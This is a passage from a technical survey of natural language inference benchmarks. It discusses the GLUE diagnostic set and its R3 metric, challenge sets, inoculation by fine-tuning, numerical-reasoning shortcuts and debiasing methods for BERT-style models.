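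Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa generate the new words, and the program keeps a word only if a model assigns it a higher probability in that position than the original. The new word must also be the same part of speech as the original and fit both sentences. Zgreabăn and colleagues made at least 20 variants of each of about 9,900 SNLI and MultiNLI problems. They checked 300 variants by hand and found that the original label was still correct for all of them.

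Fine-tuned models and two prompted ones, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored about as well on individual variants as on the original problems. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted a problem as solved only if a model got a set share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy when the required share was around 50% and fell below it at higher shares. Models generally had more trouble with replaced verbs than with replaced nouns, and the least trouble with replaced adjectives.

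Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly, but the 50% figure sounds worse than it is. A model could get every variant right for 85 problems in 100, half of them right for 10 and none right for 5. If its accuracy on the original problems were 90%, its matching point would be 50%, although it was inconsistent on only 10 problems in 100. The models do sometimes change their answer when a change of word shouldn't affect it. Still, their accuracy on individual variants held steady, whereas the 2018 models lost 22 to 33 points when the answer depended on how two words were related.

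## Expert-written examples tagged by linguistic phenomenon

A program can append a phrase or swap a word, but it can't easily find a newspaper sentence whose meaning depends on the difference between "almost finished" and "barely finished", so experts have to look for such examples. The best-known NLI test of this kind is the GLUE diagnostic set, which Wang and colleagues released in 2018. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark that ranks systems by their average score on nine language tasks, including MultiNLI. The diagnostic examples don't count towards that average, and are meant to show which kinds of inference a system gets right.

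### FraCaS, the model for the set

Wang and colleagues based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS, a test suite for computational semantics that a research consortium published in 1996. In a survey of diagnostic datasets, AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) describe FraCaS as 346 problems, each with one to five premises and a yes/no question. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. One problem gives the premise "Mary used her workstation" and asks whether Mary is female, and the answer is "yes" because of "her".

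The FraCaS problems include 80 on quantifiers such as "every" and "most", 75 on time and 55 on ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply), but only 8 on verbs. The FraCaS project didn't evaluate systems on any of the problems.

FraCaS tests linguistic theories, so its examples are minimal and uniform, and no answer depends on world knowledge. Wang and colleagues wanted to test trained models on varied text. They used mostly natural sentences, gave each example a single premise, and added a category for world knowledge and common sense.

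### Editing natural sentences into pairs

The experts started from a phenomenon, looked for a sentence they could easily turn into an example of it, and edited that sentence to produce a pair. They changed as little as possible, so the two sentences share most of their words and structure. They made 100 pairs each from news articles, Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and computational linguistics papers, and invented another 150.

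They then labelled every pair twice, taking each sentence in turn as the premise. The 550 pairs therefore gave 1,100 examples. (The released file has 1,104, by AL Jallad and colleagues' count.) These pairs come from the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models:

| Sentence 1 | Change in sentence 2 | Label, 1 as premise | Label, 2 as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Adam were whispering in the theater. | "whispering quietly" | Entailment | Entailment |
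| Tom and Adam were whispering in the theater. | "whispering loudly" | Neutral | Entailment |
| Some dogs like to scratch their ears. | "Some animals" | Entailment | Neutral |
| All dogs like to scratch their ears. | "All animals" | Neutral | Entailment |
| The water is too hot. | "too cold" | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Labelling each pair in both directions makes word overlap much less useful as a shortcut. Swapping premise and hypothesis hardly changes the overlap, so a model that relies on it will tend to give the same answer both ways. It then gets at least one direction wrong whenever the two labels differ, as they do in the three middle rows.

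The experts also made several pairs with different labels from one source where they could. For example, one paper contained the phrase "it is quite straightforward to see". Replacing "straightforward" with "easy" gives an entailment, replacing it with "difficult" gives a contradiction, and replacing it with "important" gives a neutral pair. A model therefore often has to distinguish a word change that preserves the meaning from one that adds information. The Breaking NLI set hardly tests this. Overall, 42% of the examples are entailments, 35% are neutral and 23% are contradictions.

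### Deciding when two sentences describe the same event

The diagnostic set labels "John ate pasta for dinner" and "John ate pasta for breakfast" as neutral towards each other, since John may have done both. SNLI's convention is that both sentences describe the same event, so the pair would be a contradiction there.

AL Jallad and colleagues quote the GLUE team's rule for deciding whether two sentences describe the same things and events. Under this rule, two noun phrases with the same description refer to the same thing. Two verbs describe the same event only if their core arguments (roughly, who did it and to what) also match, unless another detail singles out the event. So climbing into a Lincoln doesn't contradict climbing into a Mazda, because the cars differ and there may have been two occasions. The GLUE team admitted that the rule was imperfect. Anyone who disagreed with it could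 merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, since disputes about whether two events are the same nearly always concern the choice between those two labels.

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MultiNLI, whose contradictions, like SNLI's, concern a single situation. Such a model could therefore lose a point even if it had learned what the words "Lincoln" and "Mazda" mean.

### Four broad categories and about thirty narrow ones

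Each example has one or more tags, and each tag belongs to one of four broad categories:

| Category | Example | Number | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (the meanings of words) | "The new gaming console is affordable" contradicts the same sentence with "unaffordable" | 368 | 42 / 31 / 27% |
| Predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke" | 424 | 49 / 37 / 14% |
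| Logic | "Life is either a daring adventure or nothing at all" doesn't entail that life is a daring adventure | 364 | 35 / 38 / 27% |
| Knowledge and common sense | If Cruz derided "any plan" of a certain kind, he derided "any bill" of that kind, because a bill is a kind of plan | 284 | 42 / 26 / 32% |

The category counts add up to 1,440 because many examples belong to more than one category. For example, the pair "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird" has tags for quantifiers (under lexical semantics) and double negation (under logic).

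The narrow categories subdivide the broad ones. *Factivity*, for example, covers words that determine whether an embedded statement is true. Both "I recognize that X" and "I did not recognize that X" entail X, but "I believe that X" doesn't. *Intersectivity* covers whether an adjective still applies when the noun changes. An old surgeon who is also a violinist is an old violinist, but a skilled surgeon who is also a violinist may not be a skilled violinist. *Monotonicity* covers the reversal between "some dogs" and "all dogs" in the table of pairs above.

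Wang and colleagues based their categories broadly on issues that linguists have studied, not on any particular theory. They don't claim that these categories are the only possible ones.

### Scoring with R3

Since the labels are unbalanced, accuracy would reward a system for favouring "entailment". Wang and colleagues instead report $R_3$, a three-class version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that Jan Gorodkin published in 2004. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $p_k$ the share of examples whose correct label is $k$, and $q_k$ the share of the model's answers that are $k$. Then

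$$R_3 = \frac{a - \sum_k p_k q_k}{\sqrt{\left(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\right)}}$$

The sum $\sum_k p_k q_k$ is the accuracy the model would get, on average, if someone shuffled its answers at random among the examples. The numerator is therefore the part of the accuracy that comes from matching answers to particular examples. The denominator scales the result so that a perfect model gets 1. A negative score means the model's accuracy is lower than the average accuracy of its shuffled answers.

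Take 100 examples with the diagnostic set's mix of 42 entailments, 35 neutral pairs and 23 contradictions. A system that always answers "entailment" gets 42 right, so $a = 0.42$. All its answers are "entailment", so shuffling them changes nothing:

$$a - \sum_k p_k q_k = 0.42 - (0.42 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0 + 0.23 \times 0) = 0$$

The denominator is also 0, so $R_3$ is set to 0 by convention. This is sensible because a system that answers "entailment" for a random 90% of the examples and "neutral" for the rest has an expected numerator of 0 and a nonzero denominator.

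$R_3$ is easier to interpret after converting it back to accuracy. If a model gives each label as often as that label is correct, the formula for this set reduces to

$$R_3 = \frac{a - 0.352}{0.648},$$

so an $R_3$ of 0.28 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53% and an $R_3$ of 0.80 to about 87%.

### Checks for shortcuts and a human score

Wang and colleagues tested whether the annotation artifacts of SNLI and MultiNLI also appeared in the new examples. They trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. On the diagnostic set, the SNLI classifier was 32.7% accurate and the MultiNLI classifier 36.4%. Both scores are close to random guessing and below the 42% for always answering "entailment".

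The way the pairs are built makes this result likely. Nearly every sentence serves as a hypothesis in one direction and a premise in the other, and its partner differs by only a few words, so a hypothesis alone reveals little about the label. But the check covers only patterns that a classifier can learn from SNLI or MultiNLI, and it misses any that require comparing the two sentences.

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) looked for such patterns in a Russian translation of the set, which has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". One rule predicts "not entailment" if the sentences differ in length by more than ten tokens. It applies to 24.3% of the examples and is right on 65.2% of those. A rule based on words like "not" and "never" appearing in only one sentence applies to 29.3% and is right on 66.3%. These are small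 gains, because about 58% of all the examples are "not entailment". A rule that predicts "entailment" when the two sentences have exactly the same vocabulary is right 64.4% of the time, well above the 42% base rate, but it applies to only 4% of the examples. The set does contain surface patterns, but the ones found here are weak, and some of the gain may be luck from trying many rules.

To estimate human performance, six NLP researchers labelled a random sample of 50 pairs in both directions. Their average $R_3$ was 0.80, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Untrained readers might well score lower than these specialists.

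Debatable labels probably explain some of the gap between 0.80 and 1. "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" is labelled as entailing the same sentence with "someone" in place of "everyone". But when the premise is about "all context words" and the hypothesis is about "some context words", the label is neutral, even though the inference seems to be the same.

### Scores of the first models

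Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems. Twelve were BiLSTMs, with or without attention between the two sentences and with or without pretrained word vectors that depend on context. These vectors came from either ELMo, which is a pair of language models, or CoVe, which is part of an English-to-German translation system. The researchers trained one version of each design on each task separately and another on all the GLUE tasks together. The other five systems were general-purpose sentence encoders, including InferSent.

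Here are eight of them. The BiLSTMs were trained on one task at a time unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Model | MultiNLI (matched) | Whole set, $R_3$ | Lexical semantics | Predicate-argument structure | Logic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.3% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BiLSTM + ELMo | 72.9% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM + attention | 74.2% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
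| BiLSTM + attention + ELMo | 76.9% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| The same, trained on all tasks | 74.1% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GenSen | 71.4% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| InferSent | 66.1% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Bag of words | 56.0% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The best score on the whole set is 0.28, far below the human 0.80. The same model got 76.9% on MultiNLI. If its answers there were evenly spread over the three labels, that accuracy corresponds to an $R_3$ of about 0.65, so its score on the diagnostic set was less than half as high on the same scale. (BERT and later models do better, as a later section explains.)

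Scores tend to be higher on predicate-argument structure than on logic. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models grasped sentence structure better than logic, because the experts chose which sentences to include, and nothing ensures that they chose equally difficult ones in each category. $R_3$ corrects for the mix of labels but not for difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing one model's scores across categories and recommend comparing different models on the same category.

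By that standard, attention looks more useful than ELMo or CoVe, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it's especially important for generalization in NLI. Among the BiLSTMs trained on single tasks, adding attention alone raised the overall score from 0.21 to 0.25, while adding ELMo alone lowered it to 0.20. But among those trained on all tasks, adding attention alone lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.18, so the conclusion holds only for the single-task models.

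Training on all the tasks together improved the average GLUE score of the models with attention and ELMo, but lowered the diagnostic-set scores of five of the six designs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other tasks interfered with MultiNLI. On the knowledge examples, however, all six designs scored 0.01 to 0.09 higher after training on all tasks, perhaps because the other tasks include text from Wikipedia and the news.

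### Quantifiers, negation and restrictive modifiers

Wang and colleagues also published scores for six narrow categories. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Universal quantifiers | Morphological negation | Double negation | Restrictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| BiLSTM + ELMo | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| BiLSTM + attention | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
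| BiLSTM + attention + ELMo | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| The same, trained on all tasks | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| GenSen | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Bag of words | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.15 |

**Universal quantifiers** are words like "all" and "every". One model scored 0.85 on these examples, above the human average for the whole set. After reading them, Wang and colleagues concluded that a cue such as the word "all" is often enough to get the right answer. For instance, if "everyone" in the premise becomes "no one" in the hypothesis, a model can answer "contradiction" without working out what the sentences claim. The bag-of-words model scored only 0.03, perhaps for the same reason that such a model did worst on the antonym test.

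**Double negation** occurs in phrases like "not impossible". Wang and colleagues report that ELMo reduces models' difficulty with it and that CoVe does so to some degree. ELMo probably helps because its vector for "impossible" can change when "not" comes before it. Its gain was large only in the models trained on single tasks, where it raised the plain BiLSTM's score from 0.04 to 0.42. In the models trained on all tasks, ELMo raised the score from −0.08 to 0.02 without attention and from −0.12 to 0.05 with it. CoVe helped only the models trained on all tasks.

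Another reason for caution is that the two single-task models with ELMo in the published table have identical scores in five of the six narrow categories, although their overall scores differ by 0.08. Either these categories are so small that ties are common, or the table contains a mistake. In both cases, the second score of 0.42 adds little evidence beyond the first.

**Restrictivity** is about whether a modifier narrows down what a phrase refers to. Someone who finished "all of my homework due today" may not have finished all of their homework, because some may be due later. Someone who got rid of "all those pesky bedbugs" did get rid of all those bedbugs, because "pesky" only adds a comment. Fourteen of the 17 systems scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.09.

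Wang and colleagues attribute this to subtle questions of quantifier scope. The scores could be negative, and not just near zero, because the models learned a shortcut. Deleting a modifier usually produces an entailment, as when "a red car" becomes "a car", so a model that has learned this pattern will get cases like the homework one wrong. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortcut in the downward monotonicity examples, like the one about "all dogs". The models treated deleting a word, or making it more general, as a sign of entailment even where the inference runs the other way.

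### How much a narrow category can support

Wang and colleagues count examples only for the four broad categories, but other studies give some idea of the size of the narrow ones. For *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021), Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues wanted examples that each tested a single skill, so they merged a few categories that overlapped heavily, such as negation and double negation, and dropped most other examples with several tags. That left 811 examples in 20 categories, with an average of about 40 and a minimum of 15 in each. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) collected 93 monotonicity examples from the set, across three narrow categories.

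So a typical narrow category probably has 30 or 40 examples, and some have far fewer. If a model's true accuracy on some phenomenon is 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about

$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is 32% to 68% for 30 examples and 25% to 75% for 15. For the whole set it's 47% to 53%. The real ranges are wider, because the two directions of a pair are not independent tests.

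$R_3$ can be even less stable when one label dominates a category. Suppose a category has 18 entailment pairs and 2 neutral pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 18 right and has an $R_3$ of 0. If it changes one answer to label a neutral pair correctly, its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but its $R_3$ jumps to 0.69.

Double negation may well be a category of this kind. The first rows of the Hugging Face copy include 12 double-negation examples, all of them entailments. If most of the others are too, the difference between 0.04 and 0.42 could depend on a few answers. Eight of the 17 systems have exactly the same score on restrictivity, −0.15, which suggests that this category also has few examples.

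A narrow category can therefore support a claim about a very large difference, such as the one between the bag-of-words model and the rest on universal quantifiers. It can also show that nearly all models fail in the same direction, as they do on restrictivity, but it can't be used to rank models whose scores are close. Wang and colleagues present the set as a tool for analysis, not a benchmark. They recommend using it to read through a model's errors and find ideas for harder tests, and a few dozen well-chosen examples are enough for those purposes.

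### No common list of phenomena

Later suites also tag their examples, but with different categories. AL Jallad and colleagues compared the diagnostic datasets for English, Arabic and Chinese and found no agreed list of phenomena or names for the categories. Adjectives and ellipsis are broad categories in FraCaS but belong to predicate-argument structure in GLUE. FraCaS has a single category for quantifiers, while GLUE puts the step from "most" to "many" under lexical semantics and that from "all parakeets" to "my parakeet" under logic.

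Two suites can define the same tag differently. The 2019 monotonicity study found that FraCaS and GLUE use different criteria for monotonicity, and it had to reclassify examples before combining them. A model's score on "quantifiers" or "monotonicity" in one suite therefore can't be compared directly with its score on the same tag in another.

The later suites mostly extend the approach to other languages:

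- **ALUE** (2021) is an Arabic benchmark with 1,147 diagnostic pairs. It makes quantification a fifth broad category and adds topicalization, which means moving a phrase to the front of a sentence.
- **CLUE**, a Chinese benchmark, has nine broad categories and no narrow ones. Comparatives and the time of events have categories of their own, much as they did in FraCaS.
- **NaN-NLI** (2022) covers one phenomenon in depth, negation that applies to only part of a clause, as in "a not very helpful reply".

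Professional translators and linguists produced a Russian version of the GLUE examples, and Morger (2023), in *SweDiagnostics*, translated the whole set into Swedish by hand.

AL Jallad and colleagues propose a standard for diagnostic datasets, similar to the ISO standards in industry, with one hierarchy of phenomena that linguists would oversee. This would settle what each category means but wouldn't by itself make scores comparable across suites, because two teams could follow the same definition of double negation and write examples of very different difficulty.

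## What happens when models train on such examples

A low score on a challenge set can mean that the model is unable to learn the skill being tested, or only that its training data contained no similar examples. One way to tell these apart is to train the model on a few examples from the set and see whether the failure goes away. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, call this inoculation, after the medical practice of exposing a patient to a small amount of a pathogen.

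### The procedure and its three outcomes

Inoculation starts from a model that has already trained on an ordinary dataset, here MultiNLI:

1. Measure its accuracy on the ordinary test data and on the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, up to 1,000. Stop once accuracy on MultiNLI's development data has gone five passes without improving.
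3. Measure both accuracies again, using challenge examples that the model hasn't trained on.

Stopping by MultiNLI accuracy avoids using up more challenge examples and gives some protection against the model forgetting its original task. Liu, Schwartz and Smith distinguish three results:

| What happens | What they take it to show |
|---|---|
| The gap closes and MultiNLI accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety, and the model could have learned the skill |
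| Neither accuracy changes | The model has a basic weakness, since it can't adapt even after seeing examples |
| MultiNLI accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their labels are mixed differently or one contains an artifact |

They applied this to five of the six stress tests, using the ESIM and Decomposable Attention models. They left out the antonym test because fine-tuning on it would only teach a model to always answer "contradiction".

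| Test | Effect on the gap | Effect on MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Both models close it quickly (ESIM closes over 90% of it with 100 examples) | Stays high |
| Negation | The same | Stays high |
| Misspelling | Hardly changes | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | Hardly changes | Unchanged |
| Numbers | Closes completely, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention | Falls substantially |

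A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith conclude that the word-overlap and negation tests are hard because of gaps in the training data that are easy to fill, not because the models can't represent the meaning of the sentences.

The length-mismatch result means little for ESIM, because ESIM lost only 2.5 points on padded premises to begin with. The sentence encoders that Naik and colleagues tested had lost between 10 and 26 points.

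For misspellings, Liu, Schwartz and Smith also trained a version of ESIM that reads each word's letters, and it adapted no better. They infer that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words. But the result shows only that a thousand examples weren't enough, which may be because nearly every misspelled word is new, whereas "and true is true" is the same string every time.

### A repair that works for one phrase

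An earlier experiment by Naik and colleagues makes the quick recovery on appended text look less impressive. They retrained their BiLSTM baseline on examples containing "false is not true". Its accuracy on the negation test, with that phrase appended, rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to the 70.2% it had scored on unaltered pairs. But when they appended "green is not red" instead, the retrained model scored only 49.0%.

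The retrained model had learned to ignore one phrase, not obviously true statements at the end of a hypothesis in general, or the new phrase would have done little harm. The swap is not entirely fair, because "green" and "red" often describe things in ordinary sentences and "true" and "false" seldom do, so a model has more reason to treat a colour as new information. Even so, a reader who understood why the earlier phrase was irrelevant would not be confused by this one.

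This limits what we can conclude from the finding that the gap closes easily, but doesn't refute it. MultiNLI lacks sentences with irrelevant tautologies, and adding some helps. But models may need separate examples for each kind of added text, much as they seemed to for each pair of mutually exclusive words in the Breaking NLI set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith tested their inoculated models only on the phrase used in training, so ESIM might still cope better with a new phrase than the BiLSTM did. Training on many phrases and testing on another would be a better experiment.

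### Solving the number test without arithmetic

ESIM closed its whole gap on the number test after training on 100 examples. A network is unlikely to learn to compare quantities from so few, so Liu, Schwartz and Smith looked for another explanation. They found that three rules that don't use the numbers at all label 82% of the test correctly.

The rules depend on where "more than" or "less than" occurs. Liu, Schwartz and Smith state them as follows:

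- If neither sentence contains one of the phrases, answer "contradiction".
- If the hypothesis contains one, answer "neutral".
- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment".

The middle rule can't be right for the test as Naik and colleagues describe it. In their example about Tim's cement, the phrase is in the hypothesis of the entailment pair and in the premise of the neutral pair.

The published counts suggest what happened. They match Naik and colleagues' rules exactly once "premise" and "hypothesis" change places, as they do in this table:

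| Where the phrase occurs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Rule's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 0 | 0 | 1,235 | Contradiction | 1,235 |
| In the premise | 66 | 2,532 | 66 | Neutral | 2,532 |
| Only in the hypothesis | 2,466 | 0 | 1,231 | Entailment | 2,466 |

All 2,532 neutral pairs are in the row where the construction puts them, and the contradictions with and without a phrase are nearly equal in number, as expected if a program chose between two rules at random. The 66 stray entailments and 66 stray contradictions would also make sense if 66 of the original word problems already contained "more than" or "less than", because each would produce one entailment and one contradiction.

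The released files make such a mix-up easy because they call the two sentences "sentence1" and "sentence2" rather than premise and hypothesis, as the code for pietrolesci's copy on Hugging Face shows. The labels themselves are probably correct. Q-REAS, the hand-built system that compares quantities, scored 63.3% on this test. If the test had its sentences in the wrong order, correct arithmetic would give the right label only for the contradictions, which are a third of the pairs. Liu, Schwartz and Smith therefore most likely took the sentences in the opposite order from the one intended, at least when they wrote down the rules.

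Either way, the shortcut works equally well:

$$\frac{1{,}235 + 2{,}532 + 2{,}466}{7{,}596} = \frac{6{,}233}{7{,}596} \approx 82\%$$

(Their paper prints 2,446 for the last count in one place, but only 2,466 fits the total.)

A model can do better still without arithmetic. Most of the remaining errors are the 1,231 contradictions such as "350 pounds" with "more than 350 pounds". The number stays the same in these pairs but changes in entailments, so a model only has to match words to see whether the hypothesis's number also occurs in the premise. Adding that check would let the rules get 7,464 pairs right, or about 98%. This may be how BERT reached the 99.5% that Veerendranath and colleagues reported after fine-tuning.

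The same rules would explain part of the loss on MultiNLI, where "more than" and "less than" tend to go with contradiction. A model that learns to link these phrases with another label will get some ordinary pairs wrong. But few MultiNLI sentences involve quantities, so a substantial fall must have a broader cause. The experiment's design may have contributed, because Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model, and reported the one that scored best on the challenge set. A lower rate might have scored slightly worse on the number test but kept more of the original accuracy.

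They conclude from a fall in the original score that the challenge set probably covers one narrow aspect of a skill. That seems right here, although the fall in accuracy was only a reason to read the examples, and reading them revealed the shortcut.

### From one range of numbers to another

When a model improves after inoculation, it may have learned the skill or only patterns specific to one dataset. To distinguish between these, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, generated examples whose features they could control, and made the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time.

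They chose two phenomena from the GLUE diagnostic set:

- **Dative alternation** is the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". If some allies promised to lend Italy some land, it follows that they promised to lend some land to Italy. The contradictory hypothesis says that they promised to lend Italy.
- **Numerical comparison** again uses "more than" and "less than". If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years and didn't last less than 5. Whether it lasted 8 is unknown.

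Rozen and colleagues turned premises from MultiNLI into templates with at least four gaps, and paid crowdworkers to fill each gap in six ways. Combining the answers gave hundreds of premises per template. For the number examples, each template also had 22 hypotheses. Phrases like "more than" could occur in the premise, the hypothesis or both, which removes the simple pattern behind the three rules. The method produced about 91,000 dative examples and 602,000 number examples.

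Before inoculation, BERT did badly on both:

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | 83.6% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Dative alternation | 99.9% | – | 2.3% | 50.8% |
| Numbers | 50.3% | 1.7% | 55.3% | 39.8% |

The model answered "entailment" for almost every dative pair, as one would expect from the overlap bias. It hardly ever labelled neutral pairs correctly among the number pairs.

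Fine-tuning seemed to solve both problems, even though the test used different templates from the training examples. With 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose to about 90%, and MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 2 points. Numbers took far more training. BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well and was nearly perfect after 100,000, at a cost of up to 6.5 points on MultiNLI. (An experimenter who had stopped at 1,000 examples, the limit in the earlier study, would probably have blamed the model.)

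By the logic of inoculation, these results suggest a gap in MultiNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges. It did well on new sentences with numbers in the training range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were similar to those for the 200s. Sentence structure mattered much less. Training on simple sentences and testing on complex ones, or the reverse, made a difference of only about 3 points once the model had seen 3,000 examples.

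Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorized which number was larger in particular pairs. This is feasible because a range of twenty numbers makes only $20 \times 20 = 400$ ordered pairs, so each could appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

Memorized pairs are a less convincing explanation of the earlier experiment, which used numbers from 2 to 999. That range contains almost a million ordered pairs, so 100,000 examples can cover at most about a tenth of them. If the numbers were spread evenly, the model must have handled many pairs it had never seen. Perhaps it learned a rough size for each number in its training data, which would work for new pairs of familiar numbers but fail on a range missing from training.

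Either way, the model had not learned a general rule for comparing numbers. Rozen and colleagues call this an inherent weakness and say that it contradicts the verdict that MultiNLI merely had a gap. The two conclusions conflict less than this suggests, because training on a wide enough range of examples did produce high accuracy within that range. Their experiment does show that a small, narrow set of examples will not teach the whole skill. They tested transfer only between parts of their own data, so their results don't show how well a model trained on it would do on Naik and colleagues' number test.

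The dative results were better. BERT handled verbs that weren't in the dative training examples, so what it learned wasn't limited to particular verbs such as "lend". Training on complex sentences prepared it for both simple and complex ones, but training on simple sentences didn't fully prepare it for complex ones. This suggests that an inoculation set for sentence structure needs varied structures more than varied words, while a set for numbers needs varied words more than varied structures.

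### Training against a known bias

Inoculation requires examples from the challenge set. Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and discourages the model from relying on a known shortcut. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, compared several such methods on many challenge sets to see whether fixing one weakness helped with others. All the models were BERT (base), trained on MultiNLI.

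Both main methods begin with a model deliberately limited to using the shortcut. Liu, Zheng and colleagues used three such models. One took only measures of word overlap as input, another only the hypothesis, and the third only the lengths of the two sentences. The hypothesis-only model got 60.4% of MultiNLI's mismatched pairs right. The length model got 41.3%, about 6 points better than always giving the same answer.

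**Reweighting** gives less weight to examples that the limited model finds easy. If it assigns probability $b_i$ to the correct label of example $i$, that example gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = 1 - b_i.$$

An example that the shortcut solves with 90% confidence therefore counts only 0.1, and one to which it gives a 20% chance counts 0.8.

**The bias product** multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the limited model gives it $b_k$, the combined prediction is

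$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

When the limited model is already confident and correct, the combined prediction is good regardless of the main model's output, so training does little to push the main model toward the same shortcut. Only the main model is used at test time.

The table shows the results on MultiNLI, HANS, the length-mismatch test, and a set that combines the antonym test with the Breaking NLI set.

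| Bias targeted | Method | MultiNLI | HANS | Antonyms + Breaking NLI | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 83.5% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 82.2% |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 84.2% | 69.2% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Word overlap | Bias product | 82.8% | 71.0% | 87.8% | 81.7% |
| Hypothesis only | Reweighting | 84.3% | 65.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% |
| Hypothesis only | Bias product | 83.3% | 63.8% | 85.0% | 81.1% |
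| Length | Reweighting | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Length | Bias product | 80.9% | 59.5% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| All three | Weights multiplied | 84.0% | 54.6% | 86.8% | 82.6% |
| All three | Probabilities multiplied | 81.2% | 61.5% | 88.4% | 79.9% |
| All three | Three reweighted models combined | 84.5% | 72.5% | 87.7% | 83.1% |

The clearest success is against word-overlap bias. Both methods raised scores on HANS by at least 5 points and helped a little with single-word changes, where the same bias leads models to answer "entailment". But they did worse than ordinary training on sets of "hard" examples like those of Gururangan and colleagues.

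The gains on single-word changes may come from models answering "entailment" less often rather than from learning more about word meaning. About 90% of the pairs in the merged set are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would beat every model in the table.

Targeting length raised scores on the length-mismatch test by half a point at most, but lowered them by about 3 points on MultiNLI and 4 to 7 on HANS. There was little room for improvement, since ordinary BERT scored only 1.3 points lower with a padded premise than on MultiNLI.

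Correcting for all three biases in one model did not combine the benefits of correcting for each. Multiplying the three weights gave the worst HANS score, 54.6%, compared with 69.2% when reweighting for overlap alone. Combining the answers of three separately reweighted models worked much better. Some of that gain may come simply from using several models, which usually raises accuracy, but the comparison doesn't include a combination of three ordinary BERT models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

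### Adding other training data

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried changing the data. They doubled MultiNLI's size in four ways: swapping premise and hypothesis, replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with suggestions from BERT, and paraphrasing hypotheses through machine translation into German and back. In a separate experiment with RoBERTa (base), they compared training sets, including Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and Diverse NLI (DNLI). ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models, and DNLI consists of datasets for other language tasks recast as sentence pairs.

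The column for the stress tests combines the word-overlap, negation, length-mismatch and misspelling tests.

| Model and training data | MultiNLI | Stress tests | Antonyms + Breaking NLI | GLUE diagnostic set (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: MultiNLI | 83.5% | 63.5% | 85.6% | 0.36 |
| BERT: + swapped pairs | 83.7% | 66.5% | 86.3% | 0.35 |
| BERT: + synonyms | 83.5% | 64.3% | 85.2% | 0.34 |
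| BERT: + BERT's suggestions | 83.6% | 64.9% | 85.6% | 0.35 |
| BERT: + paraphrases | 83.7% | 64.8% | 85.7% | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa: MultiNLI | 87.4% | 66.4% | 89.6% | 0.42 |
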